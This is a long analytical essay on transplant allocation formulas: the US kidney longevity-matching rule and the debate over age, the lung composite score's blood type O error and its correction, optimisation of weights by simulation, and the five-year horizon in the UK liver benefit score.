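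The legal objection proved decisive. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money. It lets them use age when age reasonably stands in for something they need to know and can't practically measure. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, explains how officials at the Department of Health and Human Services applied this test. They considered the 15-year limit arbitrary, since a candidate 16 years older than the donor is not very different clinically from one who is 14 years older. They did accept age as one ingredient in a prediction of survival, because it stood in for conditions such as heart disease that the OPTN had no data on. (John Friedewald, who chaired the committee, told KFF Health News that the objection came from the Justice Department.)

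Eidelson found this distinction hard to defend. Any cut-off on a survival score will also exclude someone who would have qualified if they had been a year younger. If a score with several factors predicts survival better than age alone, the improvement comes from the other factors, so it can't justify including age. He also considered a more charitable explanation, that combining age with medical facts avoids publicly suggesting that older people are worth less. But he thought the officials still had to ask whether the transplant system needs to favour people who will live longer in order to do its job.

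His criticism of the reasoning seems right, although the two plans would have had different effects. The 15-year limit would have applied to most kidneys, while the rule that replaced it uses predicted survival for only the best 20%.

### The rule that took effect in 2014

The final system, in use since 4 December 2014, relies on two scores. The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) compares the predicted risk of failure of a donor's kidneys with that of kidneys from the previous year's donors. A KDPI of 20% means the risk is higher than for 20% of those donors. The original formula used ten facts about the donor, including age, diabetes, cause of death and race (since dropped). For donors aged 18 to 50, being African American raised the predicted risk as much as being 14 years older.

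The second score is estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), which has four ingredients. For a candidate aged 25 or over without diabetes, the formula is

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the candidate has had a transplant before + 0.130 if the candidate is not yet on dialysis

Lower scores mean longer expected survival. A 40-year-old who has spent five years on dialysis scores 1.27, and a 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.31. Both are just inside the best 20% of candidates. Diabetes adds 1.262 and reduces the effect of the other terms, so a 25-year-old with diabetes who isn't on dialysis scores 1.04. A 56-year-old scores at least 1.46 however healthy they are, which is too high to qualify. Friedewald's presentation to the board, OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), included the share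 of each age group in the best 20%:

| Age | Share in the best 20% |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 80.6% |
| 36–45 | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0% |

EPTS is only moderately accurate. It correctly predicts which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time, and adding every other available fact raised this to only about 71%. The committee argued that the score was accurate enough to divide candidates into two broad groups, because people at opposite ends of the scale have very different prospects. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a candidate who narrowly misses the cut-off.

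For the best kidneys, very highly sensitised candidates, prior living donors and local children come before candidates in the best 20%. Next come local candidates in the best 20%, then other local candidates of any age, and later candidates in the best 20% elsewhere. For most other kidneys, ranking within each category depends largely on waiting time, which earns one point a year. The committee said it might extend longevity matching to more kidneys if it worked well, but the OPTN has since paused a broader redesign of the kidney rules.

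Some other changes received less attention but may have mattered more to the patients they affected. Candidates with no sensitisation had been getting about 17 compatible offers a year, while those incompatible with nearly every donor got 0.09, or one every 11 years. The old rules gave four points to everyone incompatible with at least 80% of donors, which was too much for those near 80% and far too little for those near 100%. The new scale rises to 202 points, equivalent to 202 years of waiting. Because even that can't help a patient with no compatible donors nearby, the most sensitised candidates also get priority for kidneys from anywhere in the country. No commenter opposed the new points scale.

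The committee also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list years later. This helped patients, many of them from ethnic minorities, whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Eight comments opposed the change, and one OPTN committee member suggested capping the extra time. The kidney committee rejected the cap because it would have hurt minority candidates most.

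### What the compromise gave up

Friedewald also showed the board how the simulated results had changed from one proposal to the next:

| Proposal | Life years gained annually | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for the best 20% (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

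In a simulation of the 2009 rules, people over 50 received 57% of kidneys, so even the mildest proposal moved some kidneys to younger recipients. The adopted rule keeps about a third of the life years that LYFT was projected to add. Compared with LYFT, it gives people over 50 an additional 23% of all kidneys, or about 2,600 transplants a year. Dividing the lost life years by those transplants suggests that the committee gave up six to seven years of life for each one. This estimate is rough because the proposals also differed in other ways.

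The gain of 8,380 years overstates the benefit of the new rules because it includes years that recipients would have lived anyway on dialysis. It is the difference between two totals, each calculated by multiplying the number of transplants by median survival afterwards (11,365 × 12.73 years under the new rules and 11,531 × 11.82 under the old ones). The committee also reported the median gain compared with staying on the waiting list, which rose from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplying those figures by the number of transplants gives an improvement of only about 2,100 years. LYFT measured this net gain directly. EPTS leaves out survival on dialysis, partly to keep the score simple, and so favours people with a long life ahead of them over people whom a transplant would help most.

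The simulations also predicted more transplants for African American and Hispanic candidates and for highly sensitised ones. These are all predictions, but Robinson reports that after the 2014 change, transplant rates for candidates of different races did move closer together, at least at first. He attributes this mainly to the new definition of waiting time. His comparison covers only people who had reached the waiting list, and other rules changed on the same day. One of them gave candidates with blood type B access to some type A kidneys to help minority patients.

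Researchers still use LYFT. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the age group that the adopted rule excludes from priority for the best kidneys.

### What people learned by arguing

A survey might have led the OPTN in the opposite direction. The scores from the kidney exchange survey imply that more than nine in ten participants would give a kidney to a healthy 30-year-old over an equally healthy 70-year-old, yet people at the forums turned against a rule that favoured the young. Patients and clinicians have different interests from online volunteers, which may explain some of the difference. But the survey also left out Grawe's point, because its profiles gave a patient's age without mentioning how long the patient had kept the disease under control. A participant who had never thought about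 this couldn't take it into account.

The process also tested proposals against the law, which a survey can't do. The officials advised that age could count only as a substitute for medical facts. A weight based on the belief that young people simply deserve more would probably have failed that test, even if a large majority of the public supported it.

Robinson says he first thought of public input as a raw material to collect and measure, but came to believe that taking part creates opinions. Once the participants had ruled out maximising life years, they began looking for ways to increase benefit without sharply reducing any group's chances. He claims only that they came to accept an imperfect compromise, not that they reached a consensus. He thinks they accepted it partly because they had helped make it and partly because years of debate had worn them down. The second reason is a weak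 basis for legitimacy, since people who are tired of arguing may accept a rule they still think is unfair.

He is more confident that participation had an effect. He compares what the experts wanted at the start with what they got, and some of them are still angry that the system doesn't maximise benefit. The head of the nonprofit that ran the OPTN was more cynical. In an email that became public during congressional oversight, he compared public participation to hanging a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. The kidney plan changed a great deal between 2007 and 2012, which is evidence against his view. By the time the final proposal went out for comment, however, there was less left to influence. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) reports 225 responses through the public website, 54% of them in support. Sixteen comments concerned EPTS, including its accuracy and its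 use of age, and the committee left it unchanged.

### The cost in time, and who was absent

In February 2007 the Sun Journal (2007) reported that new rules could take effect that December at the earliest. They took effect seven years later, after more than 50 simulations. Some of that time went into finding a better rule, but the last 18 months came after the board had received the finished proposal. The committee's estimate implies that this 18-month delay alone lost patients about 12,500 years of post-transplant life, or about 3,200 if only the gain over staying on the waiting list counts.

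The forums were open to everyone, but attending meant flying to a hotel in another city, often at one's own expense. Robinson calls the recruitment haphazard. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patient group, and another activist got involved because his kidney specialist sat on the policy committee. Patients who were too ill or too poor to travel had less chance of being heard, and those who had not been referred for a transplant had little reason to know about the debate. Robinson considers participatory budgeting in Brazil, where organisers have provided childcare and meals, a better model.

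The public debate also left out some important questions. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found hardly any discussion of geography, although the zone where a candidate was listed affected their chances of a transplant more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. In 2017 a lung patient's lawsuit forced the OPTN to drop similar boundaries for lungs within days. OPTN (2019) then proposed removing them from kidney allocation, saying they could not be justified under the Final Rule. Participants in the debate also did not question who got onto the waiting list. Robinson explained in an interview (Russell Sage Foundation, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*) that regulators judge hospitals by their patients' survival, which gives hospitals a reason not to list someone who might struggle to get to follow-up appointments.

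Reviewers have generally shared Robinson's optimism. DemocracySpot's *Voices in the Code* (2022) welcomed a book about an algorithm that didn't end in disaster, and Venkatachalapathy (2025), in *Participatory Engineering of Algorithmic Social Technologies*, draws general lessons for regulation from it. The other speakers on Robinson's panel admired the book but had more reservations about participation. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, warned that a committee can easily treat one patient as the voice of all patients, and that adding perspectives can cause serious delays. She suggested also giving outsiders the means to audit an algorithm after its release and challenge its decisions. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University worried about who sets the terms of debate. Organisers had presented the choice as a balance between equity and utility, which can steer people away from other concerns.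 Medical urgency, for instance, had no obvious place on that scale, although the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) explains that it is central to the rules for hearts, livers and lungs.

### Citizens' juries and lay committees

Organisers can avoid haphazard attendance by choosing the participants, as they do for a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. A jury of 24 people in Minnesota considered ethical questions about organ transplants in 1986, according to Participedia. More recently, Canadian researchers held an online deliberation about a more precise form of tissue matching for kidneys. *Whose health service is it anyway?* draws on Australian juries about health spending in general and concludes that juries can give meaningful advice on broad issues.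 A doctors' organisation in Perth later sought the community's views, which is a much smaller step than changing an allocation rule.

Whether such a group chooses between patients or debates a general rule matters as much as who is in it. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. He asked a committee of local people, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, to choose from the patients doctors considered medically suitable. The committee had no clear rules and seemed to prefer men who supported families, which caused a public outcry when it became known. Grawe and the other participants in the kidney forums instead debated a rule for everyone, so they had to give reasons that would also apply to strangers.

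A jury might have told the OPTN within days whether age should count at all, and its jurors could have been chosen to include people who did not go to Dallas. The jury would have had more trouble working out the final rule. The hospitals' worry about outdated tests and the officials' objection to the 15-year limit arose only after the committee had published detailed proposals, so a jury that met once at the start would have heard neither.

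## Setting weights by simulating their consequences

The people who met in Dallas could argue about ranking patients by life years because analysts had simulated who would get the kidneys. They would have learned much less from a list of weights, because an attribute's effect on the ranking also depends on its rating scale, how much candidates differ on it, and how it is related to the other attributes.

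### Why the same weight can have different effects

Suppose a score gives up to 25 points for expected survival after a transplant and up to 5 for being hard to match. Kofi is easy to match and has a survival rating of 0.80. Lena is fairly hard to match and has a survival rating of 0.76. The committee is choosing between two scales for rating how hard a patient is to match, a steep one that reserves most of the points for extreme cases and a gentler one.

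| | Kofi | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Survival points | 20 | 19 |
| Matching points on the steep scale | 0 | 0.5 |
| Matching points on the gentler scale | 0 | 4 |
| Total with the steep scale | 20 | 19.5 |
| Total with the gentler scale | 20 | 23 |

The choice of scale determines which patient goes first, even though the weights stay the same. Survival has five times the weight of matching, but it separates the two patients by only one point because their survival ratings are close.

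Now suppose hard-to-match candidates tend to have worse prospects, and Lena's survival rating is 0.62. Even on the gentler scale she gets 15.5 + 4 = 19.5 points, and Kofi goes first again. A committee that wanted to help people like Lena would need a higher weight just to cancel this disadvantage.

This kind of bunching occurs in the real lung score. Predicted survival after transplant accounts for 25 of its 100 points. Among the adult candidates from 2023 and 2024 in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025), the prediction had a standard deviation of about 101 days. If the scale spreads its points evenly over five years, a difference of one standard deviation changes a candidate's score by only 1.4 points.

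Urgency is also worth up to 25 points, but most candidates get few of them. A candidate whom the formula expects to survive a full year on the waiting list gets less than a tenth of the 25 points (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*). The median candidate in Lyden's data had an expected survival of 328 days out of 365.

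### What went wrong for patients with type O blood

People with type O blood lack the A and B markers, and their immune systems attack cells that carry either one. Type O lungs therefore suit almost anyone, but type O patients can generally take only type O lungs. About half of the lung donors in 2019 had type O blood, and so do about half of the candidates. Type O candidates need nearly all of those lungs to get transplants at the same rate as other candidates, who can also take lungs from donors with their own blood type.

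The composite allocation score dropped the old priority for candidates with the donor's exact blood type, which had protected type O patients, and gave points for being hard to match instead. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how the OPTN calculated them. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out, the rating was

r = (100ˣ − 1) / 99

The committee used the same curve for blood type, height and sensitisation to give the biggest boost to the candidates who were hardest to match. A highly sensitised candidate can be incompatible with more than 99% of donors, but blood type never rules out more than about half. On this curve, a candidate must be incompatible with about 85% of donors to get half of the points. Type O candidates got 9.1% of the five points available, or 0.455, which was 0.41 more than type A candidates got. A type A candidate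 with about 30 more days of predicted survival after transplant would make up the difference.

The committee had kept the weight on blood type low because simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the federal contractor that analyses US transplant data, suggested that type O candidates would do better anyway. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) reported that the rate for type O candidates would rise from 1.54 to between 1.84 and 1.93 transplants per patient-year of waiting.

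The opposite happened after the score took effect in March 2023. Transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, although total transplants rose from about 670 to 780. The share of type O lungs that went to type O recipients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O candidates waited longer, and they were sicker than other candidates by the time they got a transplant.

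SRTR staff then found that their simulation had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the predicted type O transplants could never have happened. In one of the published results, type O patients made up just over 51% of recipients, though only about 50% of donors had type O blood. This might have raised suspicion, but such a small difference would have been easy to miss.

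The committee caught the problem because it had decided in advance to monitor transplants by blood type. Fairness to type O patients had been a goal all along, and the mistake was in predicting what the points would do.

### The correction and its effects

The OPTN opened a two-week public consultation in August 2023, and its board approved new points on 22 September, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). The points took effect on 27 September.

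| Blood type | Share of 2019 donors who were compatible | Points from March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 62% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 86% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The weight on blood type stayed at 5%, but the committee changed the rating scale. It first stretched the scale so that type O, the hardest type to match, had a value of 1. It then replaced the old curve with a shallower one, (25ᵘ − 1) / 24, where u is the stretched value. These changes increased type O's lead over type A from 0.41 points to 4.7. With the old scale, the same lead would have required a weight of about 57%.

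Blood type now separates candidates more than predicted post-transplant survival does, despite having a fifth of the weight. With the mix of blood types in Lyden's data, the new blood type points have a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with 1.4 for survival.

The committee had looked at eleven rating scales. One gave type O candidates five points but reduced the points for other types in a straight line, which left type B with 3.8 and type A with 1.4. In one analysis, lungs would travel an estimated median of 467 nautical miles under that scale, compared with 409 under the one the committee chose. During the consultation, some people worried that type O candidates would now get too many points (OPTN, 2023), but the committee kept its proposal.

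The change helped, but not enough to close the gap. Lyden and colleagues compared about six months before and after it, adjusting for urgency, height and other differences between candidates. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), from 40% to 52% of the type A rate before the change.

They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O candidates. About five fewer type O candidates would have died, but about five more candidates with types A and B would have, leaving total deaths at roughly 105. This exploratory estimate suggests that the correction redistributed the risk of dying without reducing it overall.

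As a side effect, the correction also reduced the advantage tall candidates have over short ones in getting lungs. Before the change, a candidate 175 cm tall had 1.65 times the transplant rate of one 160 cm tall, and afterwards 1.42 times. The points for height stayed the same, but in a score that adds all the attributes together, changing how one attribute is scored alters how much all the others matter.

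In October 2025 the OPTN's lung committee compared the two years since the correction with the two years before the composite score. Transplant rates had risen for every blood type, but least for type O. The committee also reviewed simulations that varied the weight on blood type from 0% to 50% and adjusted the other weights in proportion, with 15 runs for each policy. Higher weights narrowed but did not close the gap between blood types, and they did not increase total waiting-list deaths or median travel distance.

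The chair asked whether a better rating scale could solve the problem while the weight stayed at 5%. A new scale could do little, because type O candidates already had all five points and could extend their lead only if others lost points. Optimising the scale for transplant rates left type A with no points and helped type O only slightly. The obstacle in 2025 was therefore the weight, rather than the steep scale as in 2023.

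### Working backwards from outcomes

Committees have usually chosen some weights, waited for a simulation, and revised the weights if they disliked the results. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Dimitris Bertsimas, Nikolaos Trichakis and later Elijah Pivo, worked with UNOS to reverse this process, so that the committee chooses the outcomes it wants and an algorithm looks for weights that produce them. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) argues that outcomes are easier to debate than weights. One member of the lung committee reconsidered after seeing what the weights meant in miles, which supports this argument.

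Finding the right weights is difficult because each test requires a slow simulation. For lungs, the team used an SRTR program that replays the arrival of real donors and candidates. The program ranks the candidates for each donor by the proposed score and moves down the list until a simulated hospital accepts. It also estimates who dies waiting and how long recipients live. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how they avoided running it for every question:

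1. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six main attributes, each adding up to 100%.
2. They simulated each set 20 times, using 3,326 donated lungs and 6,546 candidates from 2009 to 2011, and averaged 47 outcomes such as deaths and travel distance.
3. For each outcome, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the result directly from the weights.
4. They used optimisation software to find the weights with the best predicted result, subject to limits on other outcomes.
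5. They ran the full simulation on the chosen weights to check the prediction.

In the simplest version, each formula in step 3 is a weighted sum:

deaths(w) ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ

The coefficients β and γ are the ones that best fit the simulated results. The version the team used for lungs joins several such formulas together, so that the effect of a weight can taper off as it rises. The optimisation problem then looks like this:

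minimise deaths(w), subject to distance(w) ≤ 167, age gap(w) ≤ 0.36, child rate(w) ≥ (1 + α) × 3.96

Further limits applied to gaps by sex, height and blood type. Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups' transplant rates. The limits are set to the simulated results under the old rules, so the new policy must do at least as well on each measure. Setting α to 0.1 requires a 10% higher transplant rate for children. Solving the problem for many values of α shows how many additional deaths would result from each increase. If no weights meet every limit, the algorithm finds the weights that miss the limits by the smallest total amount.

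The formulas are so simple that each problem takes seconds to solve, and the team built a dashboard that let people try their own targets. In one example, the user asked for the fewest total deaths, with a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles and no reduction in transplants for young children. Simulated deaths, including those after transplant, fell from 1,077 to 932.

The most influential result was a curve showing the fewest waiting-list deaths achievable at each travel distance. Reducing the weight on placement efficiency to about 10% saved many simulated lives. Reducing it further made lungs travel farther but saved few additional lives, which supported the committee's choice of 10%. The algorithm could vary only the weights because the committee had already fixed the rating scales, so it couldn't test whether changing the blood type scale would work better than changing the blood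 type weight.

### The kidney project

The OPTN's kidney committee began with weights and then moved to outcomes. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, recounts that it ran a public values exercise in autumn 2021, used the answers to set initial weights, and had the SRTR simulate them in 2022. It then wrote targets for each of ten attributes so that the MIT team could optimise. These are some of them:

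| Attribute | Target |
|---|---|
| Sensitisation | Equal access at every level, and as much access as possible for candidates incompatible with at least 99.9% of donors |
| Blood type | No loss of access, especially for types O and B |
| Predicted survival | Keep transplant rates for the best 20% of candidates, and equalise access for the rest |
| Waiting time | The longest possible median wait among recipients |
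| Distance | Short journeys, especially for lower-quality kidneys, with more leeway for children and highly sensitised candidates |

The waiting time target means giving kidneys to the people who have waited longest, although its wording sounds perverse. The two sensitisation targets conflict if taken literally, so someone has to decide how much equality to give up for the hardest-to-match patients.

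*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new algorithm cut the time needed to simulate one year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, without changing the underlying model. The paper presents results from 50,000 simulated policies. Simulating one year of each would have taken a single computer about 34 years with the old program, and takes about nine days with the new one. Committee members could explore the results and run their own optimisations on a website. The paper highlights four optimised policies that balance the goals differently, and choosing between them still required a value judgement.

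The committee never got to make that choice. In September 2023 the OPTN's board had told it to also reduce the number of unused kidneys, which required new models of how hospitals respond to offers. HRSA then ordered a pause in new continuous distribution work from 1 July 2025, until the OPTN had dealt with allocation out of sequence. One committee member was disappointed and thought the two efforts could have continued side by side (OPTN, 2025). On 24 November 2025 the committee still listed the project as paused and had turned to smaller projects such as patient education (OPTN, 2025). The kidney weights had therefore not been deployed, although they had been surveyed, simulated and optimised.

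### What simulations take for granted

The MIT team's formulas reproduced the simulator very well, with an average R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. This says nothing about whether the simulator reproduced reality. A formula can match a simulation perfectly and inherit every mistake in it. (The OPTN traced the blood type error to the 2021 version of the simulator. The MIT team had used the 2015 version, so its curves may not have been affected.)

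Actual travel distances were much longer than simulated. The MIT curve predicted a median journey of about 175 nautical miles with a 10% weight on efficiency. The actual median was 193 before the new score and 379 after it, and reached 417 in the three months after the blood type correction, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. The MIT simulations used patients from more than a decade earlier, which may explain part of the error. Predictions of waiting-list deaths also differed between teams. For the adopted lung weights, the MIT team projected 62 fewer deaths a year (about 20%), while the SRTR projected 87 fewer (40%).

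Simulators also have to assume how hospitals will respond to offers, usually based on past behaviour. In 2023 the SRTR took real match runs, reordered them under the proposed blood type points, and assumed that hospitals would accept at the same position as before. If the twelfth candidate had received the lungs, the analysis gave them to whoever was now twelfth, even if that person's hospital was much further away. Swanner warned that this might overstate travel, since hospitals might refuse distant lungs. For kidneys, the SRTR tested nine combinations of models. The best slightly underestimated how many kidneys would go unused, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice.

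Newer simulators make such assumptions easier to examine. Shin and colleagues criticised the SRTR's public lung simulator as an outdated black box and built one whose acceptance model users can replace. The simulator in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) can vary how often hospitals reject hearts. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) optimises a policy on data from January to March 2019 and evaluates it on the rest of that year. This tests whether the policy works for patients who weren't in the data used to optimise it, but not whether hospitals would behave differently under it.

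### Choosing the targets

Even with a perfect simulator, the committee would have to decide which outcomes count. In the October 2025 review, the share of lung candidates who got a transplant differed little by blood type, but transplant rates, which also depend on how long candidates wait, differed much more. Suppose nine in ten candidates in two groups get transplants, after an average of one month in the first group and two months in the second. The same share of each group gets transplants, but the second group's transplant rate is about half as high. A committee member asked which weight would work best across three such measures, and the presenter said they would have to consider how to combine them.

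The limits in the optimisation contain judgements too. Requiring each gap to be no larger than under the old rules treats the existing inequalities as acceptable, and rules out a policy that saves many lives but slightly widens one gap. Calling 10% the best weight on efficiency assumes that the few extra lives a lower weight would save aren't worth the additional travel, which many people would agree with but the curve can't establish.

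Targets can also favour one goal from the start. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* criticises the kidney models for aiming at long-lasting transplants and efficient distribution instead of equal access for people on the waiting list. It points out that a close tissue match earned as many points as ten years of waiting, although a match affects how long a kidney lasts about as much as one year of waiting does.

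Optimising for outcomes also changes which questions it makes sense to ask the public. Participants in the lung and kidney exercises rated how important each attribute was. In the MIT method, the committee sets targets and the weights are calculated from them, so a survey would instead ask how much further organs should travel to prevent one more death, or how much longer one group may wait so that another can catch up.

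## Value judgements inside the predicted outcome: the UK liver score

The UK's transplant benefit score (TBS) predicts how long each candidate would live with a particular liver and how long they would live without it. The candidate with the biggest difference gets the first offer, so nobody has to choose weights. But the score only counts survival over the next five years, and patients, doctors and computer scientists have argued that this works against the young.

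### Two predictions and a subtraction

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) has used the score since 20 March 2018 for most adults who need a liver. It recalculates every candidate's score whenever a suitable liver becomes available, because the score depends partly on the donor. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, describes the two statistical models behind the score.

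The waiting list model predicts how long a candidate would survive without a transplant. Statisticians estimated it from people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and counted removal from the list for worsening health as a death. The post-transplant model predicts survival with the liver on offer, based on transplants from the same years. Each model has a separate version for cancer patients.

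The waiting list model starts from the survival curve of a reference patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease, and adjusts it for everyone else:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r

S₀(t) is the reference patient's chance of being alive at time t, and r is another patient's risk of death divided by the reference patient's, based on age, blood test results and other facts. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, someone with twice the risk has a 64% chance (0.8²).

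Estimating survival without a transplant is difficult because most people on the waiting list get one. Hospitals used to give livers mainly to their sickest patients, so the people still waiting were healthier than those who had received transplants. An estimate based only on the survival of those still waiting would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who resembled those who had received transplants.

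The score is then the area between the two survival curves over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_transplant(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_waiting(t) dt

The area under a survival curve is the average time a patient would live, so the TBS is the average number of extra days alive that a transplant would give in the next five years. Surviving four years counts for more than surviving one, but time after the fifth year does not count.

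The original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) that introduced it to hospitals. The version in NHSBT's 2025 policy uses 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood test results and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

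Patients with "variant syndromes", who need a new liver for reasons that the usual measures of liver failure don't pick up, never get a score. NHSBT ranks them by waiting time instead. For each liver that reaches this stage, a random draw gives them a 10% chance of being offered it first, up from 3% when the scheme began.

### How experts chose the aim

The working unit that recommended transplant benefit in November 2014 did not start from nothing. NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group had agreed to look at a national scheme in 2009, and a consensus conference in 2012 had already favoured benefit, subject to more work. The unit simulated three rules on the candidates and donors of 2013 and compared them with what had happened that year. Its presentation to hospitals gives the results:

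| Who comes first | Deaths and removals from the list | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Actual system in 2013 | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest survival with a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

Patient-years are the sum of expected survival on the waiting list and after transplant. Ranking by benefit did best on this measure, but only narrowly. Ranking by need prevented as many deaths and achieved 89% of the improvement in patient-years, using one prediction instead of two.

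The unit's brief covered only deaths on the list and survival from registration, so a rule got no credit for shortening the longest waits or sparing people years of severe illness.

Patient groups could comment on the scheme in 2014 and 2015, before the advisory group approved it in principle in May 2015. One patient group identified the main problem three years before the score was first used to rank patients. It warned that counting only the first five years would understate what younger patients stood to gain, and that the scheme ignored the greater number of years lost when a young person dies. Its feedback appears in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a 2024 critique by four computer scientists, including Narayanan and Wang.

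NHSBT kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as explaining that five-year data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it meant that the availability of data determined whose future years mattered.

### What the five-year horizon hides

Suppose a liver would suit both Mina, who is 30, and Noel, who is 65. Both are invented, but their figures for the first five years are close to typical predictions for their age groups.

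| Average years of life | Mina, 30 | Noel, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, with the transplant | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| First five years, without it | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **1.9** | **3.7** |
| After five years, with the transplant | 25 | 9 |
| After five years, without it | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Lifetime benefit** | **26.3** | **12.7** |

Noel gets the liver by a wide margin, although Mina would gain more than twice as many years over her lifetime.

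The cap has this effect because it makes nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant look alike. About 85% of recipients survive five years, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, so most candidates have an average predicted survival close to four and a half years out of a possible five. Candidates therefore differ mainly in how soon they would die without a transplant, and young people tend to survive longer without one.

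*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) measured this using the records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. For patients aged 60 or over, the median predictions were 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one. For those aged 25 to 49, they were 861 and 1,573. The two age groups therefore differ by 598 days without a transplant but only 26 with one. The median TBS was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

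Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though the case for adopting it was that it would also account for survival after transplant. The 2013 simulation had already suggested this, since adding the prediction of post-transplant survival changed little.

A longer horizon would not necessarily put Mina first. Suppose that between years five and ten she would live 3.9 years with the transplant and 0.5 without it, while Noel would live 3.4 years with it and none without. The transplant adds 3.4 years for each of them in that period, so Noel still leads over the full ten years, by 7.1 to 5.3. Mina overtakes him only if the count goes on long enough for his survival to fall well below hers.

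American data also suggest that the youngest patients don't always gain the most. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had a transplant with people who did not, over a longer period than the UK score covers. The gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those over 70. These figures also cover a limited period, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so they don't establish what a lifetime calculation would show. Given these results, though, it is hard to argue that every sound measure of benefit would give priority to the youngest adults.

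Longer-term predictions are also less accurate. NHSBT can check a five-year prediction against recent transplant patients, but a 30-year prediction depends on people treated with 1990s medicine. (The US lung score also stops at five years.) Someone has to make a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up in order to count the years that matter to a 30-year-old.

### Fewer deaths and longer waits

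NHSBT's main defence of the scheme is that fewer people died. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported on its first two years. On three measures, the scheme did what its designers had promised: deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001), patients lived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

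It is less clear that the score caused the improvement. Before 2018, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and usually chose its sickest patient. The new scheme introduced national ranking and the TBS on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better estimate of need, explains most of the improvement.

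The later record is also more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. That range includes the pandemic, when NHSBT suspended the scheme for over three months and some hospitals stopped transplants for a time. Even so, the large early fall has evidently not held in every year.

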